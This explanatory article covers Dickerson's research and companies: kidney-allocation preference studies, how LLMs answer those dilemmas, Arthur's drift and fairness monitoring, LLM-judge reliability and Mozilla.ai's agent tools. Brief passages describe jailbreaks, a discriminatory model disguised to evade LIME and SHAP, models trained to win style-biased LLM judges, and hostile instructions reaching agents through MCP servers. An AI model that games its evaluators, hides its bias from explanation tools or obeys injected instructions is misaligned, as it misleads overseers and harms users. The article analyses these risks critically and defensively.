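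A deeper worry is that people may not reason by adding up points. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Three of the researchers had worked on the original survey, so they were partly testing their own approach. In difficult cases, eight people said they had based their decision on a single important feature. One was torn between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20, and chose by the number of years. Others gave each patient points. Many narrowed down the relevant features before comparing the patients.

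This objection only partly applies to the original study, which gave each of its eight patients a separate score and so did not have to assume that people add up age, drinking and health. That works for eight patients but not for the thousands of combinations in a real exchange, where a model needs some rule for cases nobody has judged. A score that predicts the right choice also doesn't give the reason for it, which matters if a patient asks why somebody else got the kidney.

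### Language models and the same dilemmas

Dickerson, by then at Mozilla.ai, and three researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested whether large language models would answer these questions as people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) covers nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Much newer models have since come out, so the results describe that generation.

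The researchers first gave each model 14 pairs of patients from the indecision research, 60 times each. Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker when nothing else differed. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. When the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in 36% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

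The models also varied far less than people did. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6%. The researchers argued that it is fair to compare a single model with many people because a hospital or company would probably use the same model for every case. A view held by one person in six could then almost disappear from the decisions.

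On the 28 pairs from the original survey, every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. The differences were among the patients in between. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models followed one attribute regardless of the others, whereas people were more willing to make trade-offs. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama always chose the lighter drinker. The models' priorities were also not very stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first when they could not see their earlier answers.

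A third set of questions came from research on unstable moral preferences. When more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models did too. In contested cases, most models often chose differently from the majority of people. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting. Agreement on easy cases is poor evidence that a model's choices reflect people's values, because the hard cases are the ones where somebody might ask it for advice.

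When the researchers added the option of a coin flip, the models hardly ever took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. The models still rarely declined to choose when the researchers tried other wordings, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, brought the models' answers closer to people's. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on 10 more answers from each person. Qwen 3 14B improved the most, with accuracy rising from 58% to 77% when people had to choose a patient and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin. None of the four models had flipped coins before fine-tuning. Afterward they did, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen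 a patient, and they did not flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models' input did not identify who was answering and people disagree about the same patients. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% and 64% on the same tests. The fine-tuned language model had no clear advantage in predicting choices like these over a method whose rules anyone can read.

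## Monitoring deployed AI at Arthur and Mozilla.ai

Developers test a model on existing data, but the model then has to work on data that arrive later. The potentials in Dickerson's kidney research had the same weakness. Arthur's *Data Drift Metrics*, part of the company's documentation, lists some ordinary ways for a model to go wrong after release. A data supplier starts writing −1 for missing values it used to leave blank. A faulty sensor reports a tenth of the true reading. Younger people join a service that mostly had older users. An event such as the covid-19 pandemic changes the world, and the patterns the model learned no longer hold. In all these cases the software keeps producing answers without crashing, but more of them are wrong.

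### Measuring drift

Arthur's software records a deployed model's inputs and outputs. It then compares them with a reference dataset, such as the training data, to look for drift, a change in the data since the developers built the model.

One drift measure it supports is the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the share of records in each category. If r is a category's share of the reference data and c is its share of the current data, Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics* gives the formula as:

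> PSI = sum over all categories of (c − r) × ln(c / r)

The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose 80% of the applications a lender used to build its model came from salaried people and 20% from the self-employed, and this month the shares are 60% and 40%.

| Category | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
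| Salaried | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 × ln(0.75) = 0.0575 |
| Self-employed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.1386 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.196 |

Under Arthur's rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift to watch, and 0.25 or more as a significant shift that often prompts a review or retraining. The lender's PSI of 0.196 is moderate. It would reach 0.25 if the self-employed share rose to about 43%.

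These thresholds do not depend on the number of records. Arthur suggests calculating PSI for periods as short as five minutes, but with ten equal categories and only 50 records, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.2. The sample query in the documentation also leaves out any category that is missing from the current data. If self-employed applicants disappeared from the data, perhaps because a web form broke, the query would return about 0.04, well within the stable range. The full formula, with the tiny minimum share that Arthur substitutes for zero, would return about 2.5.

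A company can compare each period with the previous 30 days instead of the original data. This detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because the baseline moves with them.

### Fairness and explanations

A model can be accurate overall and still treat one group badly, so Arthur also checks for differences between groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 older applicants would repay a loan, but only 50 of every 100 younger ones. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The model is fair if judged by its error rates, which are equal, but unfair if judged by approval rates (76% for older applicants and 55% for younger ones) or by the share of approved applicants who repay (95% and 82%).

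*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, a 2022 position paper from Arthur by Datta, Nissani and colleagues including Dickerson, cites more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Most fall into three families, and no model can satisfy all three unless it is perfect or trivial. Arthur left the choice of definition to its customers. Its chief executive, Adam Wenchel, told TechCrunch in 2022 that it had worked on adjusting models' outputs automatically to meet "whatever fairness constraints the customers want to achieve". Somebody has to make a moral choice before the software can do anything, as with the edge weights in a kidney exchange.

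Arthur also offered explanations of single decisions. Common methods vary the inputs around one case, record the outputs, and fit a simple model that approximates the original model for similar cases. For a refused applicant, this might show that income counted most. Datta and colleagues questioned how reliable such explanations are, because the simple model holds only for those similar cases. They cited research in which a discriminatory model was disguised so that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, did not reveal its discrimination. Explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

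They advised more use of models that people can read directly, and more scepticism towards black-box models. Arthur, meanwhile, was selling what it called in a funding announcement "prediction-level explanations, even for black box models" (Arthur, 2020). The paper reports no new experiments, but its criticism is more credible because the people making it had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

### Screening language models

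Language models bring further risks, such as leaks of personal data and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Arthur's "GenAI firewall" detects both, according to a biography published with Dickerson's talk *Do the Boring Stuff to Make Open Source AI Win*. Dataconomy reported that Arthur later open-sourced an engine that checks AI outputs in real time.

Such a filter has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are hostile, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless messages. It stops 95 attacks, misses five and flags 999 harmless messages. A company that finds this too disruptive will probably loosen the filter and let more attacks through.

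### Errors without a true answer

A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out everyone its model wrongly turned down.

Arthur's documentation describes drift as a common stand-in for accuracy when true answers arrive late or never. Measured drift doesn't always track accuracy, though. Suppose the lender's applicants stay at 80% salaried and 20% self-employed, but a recession doubles the rate at which self-employed people default. The PSI is zero, while the model approves many loans that will go bad. This kind of change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer is called concept drift. Where there are no true answers, the documentation suggests monitoring the model's predictions instead, but here they wouldn't change either, because the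 same kinds of people are still applying. Conversely, a successful advertising campaign could push the PSI above 0.25 without making any predictions worse.

### Founders and funding

Wenchel founded Arthur with Liz O'Sullivan, Keegan Hines and Dickerson. The company dates its founding to 2018, but some press reports give 2019, the year of its public launch. Glover (2019) covered the launch in *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*.

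| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead or named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | December 2019 | $3.3 million | Index Ventures, Homebrew, Work-Bench Capital, AME Ventures |
| Series A | December 2020 | $15 million | Index Ventures (lead) |
| Series B | September 2022 | $42 million | Acrew Capital and Greycroft (leads) |

The three rounds add up to $60.3 million, and FinSMEs' *Arthur raises $42M in Series B funding* (2022) also gave a total of more than $60 million. Dickerson's biographies give $55 million, which is probably wrong, since no combination of the rounds adds up to that amount.

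Arthur grew from 17 employees at its Series A to 55 at its Series B, according to TechCrunch. Its early customers included the health insurer Humana. SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications’ accuracy* (2022) described a competitive market and named Arize AI, which had raised $38 million that month, as a rival. Four years later the software company Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, according to NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026).

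Wenchel was still running Arthur in September 2026, when AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) ranked it tenth among ethical AI platforms. By then the company had moved into AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions. In its review of 2025, Arthur described a new product that finds the agents running inside a company and applies rules to them.

### Language models as judges

When a loan falls due, the lender learns whether the model predicted repayment correctly. But a chatbot's advice often has no single right answer, so developers commonly use an LLM judge, a second language model, to grade it. Dickerson helped test these judges in two studies, the first of which Arthur sponsored.

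In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 questions. A language model judge compares each model's answers with those from an older version of GPT-4, and these verdicts are used to rank the models. The researchers also had the judge score five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

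They then altered the answers of the top-performing model they tested and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is not quite even, because the sarcastic version was a complete rewrite of the answer, while the wrong version differed by only one fact. Even so, most people asking for medical or legal advice would prefer a rude answer to a false one.

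Training a model to score well with such a judge may improve little else. After the researchers trained one model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. On SOS-Bench, their own collection of 19 tests with known answers, its safety score rose by 5.0 points and its instruction-following score by 1.9, but its world-knowledge score fell by 1.8.

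Like the judges, people favour style. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM, a set of tests with fixed answers. The judge's score may therefore be a fair guide to what users prefer, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of truth or safety.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked whether judges follow their own scoring criteria on the same benchmark. If they do, their scores on the five criteria should predict their overall verdict. The researchers fitted this equation:

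> verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. For some judges, neither explained most of the variation in the verdicts.

| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
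| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The judges also hardly distinguished between the criteria, and most pairs had correlations above 0.93. But what the equation leaves out may not all be noise. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that gave safety a lot of weight in a medical question and none in a coding question would be following those instructions, but no single set of weights could reproduce its verdicts.

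Arena-Hard-Auto ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, the same method that turned survey choices between kidney patients into scores. After this step, the five criteria explained nearly all the variation and the ranking looked very stable. Feuer and colleagues argued that this stability hides uncertainty, partly because the method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Some of the stability is legitimate because averaging over 500 questions removes random error, though it doesn't remove a consistent preference for style.

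Studies from 2026 attribute more of the problem to test design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models and found judges broadly trustworthy overall. But more detailed prompts made them up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching judges changed leniency by as much as 56.1 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found LLM judges more self-consistent than human experts. It also found that the median published improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, smaller than the margin of noise on every benchmark it measured. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), single verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average when researchers repeated the evaluation. A company that monitors a chatbot this way should therefore keep the judge and its prompt fixed, repeat each test and ignore small changes.

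### Language models in place of survey participants

Some companies also sell language models as substitutes for human survey respondents. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether a model told to speak as a member of a group answers as real members do. Angelina Wang had been a research fellow at Arthur, according to the company's *Research & Development* page.

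The researchers expected two problems. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and text that names a group often comes from outsiders, so a model may learn how outsiders see the group. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which narrows the range of answers the model gives.

They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. In July and August 2023 they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models the same questions, collecting 100 free-text answers per identity from each model. They then used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or of outsiders imitating the group.

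Each identity had 24 comparisons, six measures for each of four models, on the question of what it is like to have that identity in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The problem did not appear in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic.

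The models also gave a much narrower range of answers than people did. In 100 attempts, the two GPT models typically covered only three of the five categories the researchers used to sort answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Giving the model a name typical of a racial group, instead of the group's label, often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but they still differed.

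Wang and colleagues expected newer models to have the same problems as long as training stayed much the same. Their experiments could not test this, but Dickerson's 2025 kidney study found a similarly narrow range of answers in later models. A narrow range may not matter much in a pilot study meant to find questions that confuse people, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to learn how people's opinions differ.

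### Mozilla.ai and the move to agents

A wrong loan prediction does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can send an email or change a record itself, so charting its errors afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. Most of Mozilla.ai's products under Dickerson were for building agents or controlling what they do. SiliconANGLE described the early ones in August 2025, and Mozilla.ai's homepage, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*, covers the later ones.

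| Product | What it is for |
|---|---|
| any-llm | Switching between language models from different companies through one interface |
| any-agent | Building and testing agents across different software frameworks |
| any-guardrail | Switching between guardrails, models that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system |
| mcpd | Managing the servers that connect agents to outside tools and data |
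| Octonous | Carrying out everyday office tasks across a user's connected apps |
| Otari | Routing, budgeting and securing a company's language-model traffic |

The servers that mcpd manages use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released for connecting AI systems to other software. Each connection gives an agent more ways to act and adds a place where it could pick up hostile instructions.

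In 2025 Dickerson planned a commercial product for office workers who are comfortable with technology but don't write software. They would describe a repetitive task in ordinary language, and an agent would do it. Octonous fits that description. Users can review and approve each action before it runs, which is the clearest step from monitoring predictions to controlling actions. But a person who approves fifty routine actions a day will probably stop reading them. Octonous can also run tasks on a schedule, and unless someone is there to approve the actions, the agent works unchecked.

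The other checks have limits too. A guardrail is a model and makes mistakes, and any-guardrail makes guardrails easier to replace but not more accurate. Mozilla.ai has also stopped putting much effort into any-agent. According to the AI Engineer conference's profile of Dickerson, the project is "softly deprecated" and Mozilla.ai now directs developers to a smaller replacement.

### Dickerson's public views

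Dickerson has mostly discussed AI in public while promoting his company's tools. He told SiliconANGLE that developers who use a registry of MCP servers "have no idea if you can trust them" just after Mozilla.ai launched mcpd, which the site described as a curated registry. The concern is reasonable, since a malicious server could feed instructions to an agent with access to private files. But users of a curated registry would still have to rely on Mozilla.ai to check each server properly, and to check it again after every update.

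According to the AI Engineer profile, he also argues that evaluation sells when it is tied to money, compliance, security or some other business result. That is probably true of the customers who pay for monitoring, but it is less help to the people their models are used to assess. A bank that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses some interest. If it measures only its own losses, it has little reason to look for that error, even though the applicant may lose a house.

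In his talk *Do the Boring Stuff to Make Open Source AI Win*, Dickerson argued that open-source AI should compete on ease of use instead of trying to match the best closed models. He said 99% of uses don't need the newest frontier model, but gave no source in the talk's abstract. Even if he is right, the remaining 1% could account for far more than 1% of the value. Closed companies also compete on ease of use, and a chatbot in a browser needs no installation. Good design costs money, and open source alone may not pay for it. Mozilla.ai itself planned to keep its product for office workers closed, though it would run on open-source parts.

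Dickerson's case for control over infrastructure is stronger. He wants companies, communities and individuals, as well as countries, to be able to change suppliers rather than depend on one. Tools such as any-llm make it technically easy to switch models, but they cannot make two models behave alike. Replacing one judge with another produced the 56-point change in leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found. A company that changes models therefore has to test its system again, which may cost more than rewriting the code would have.

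Dickerson did not discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risk in the SiliconANGLE interview or the talk abstract, and the conference profile does not mention any views of his on either topic.
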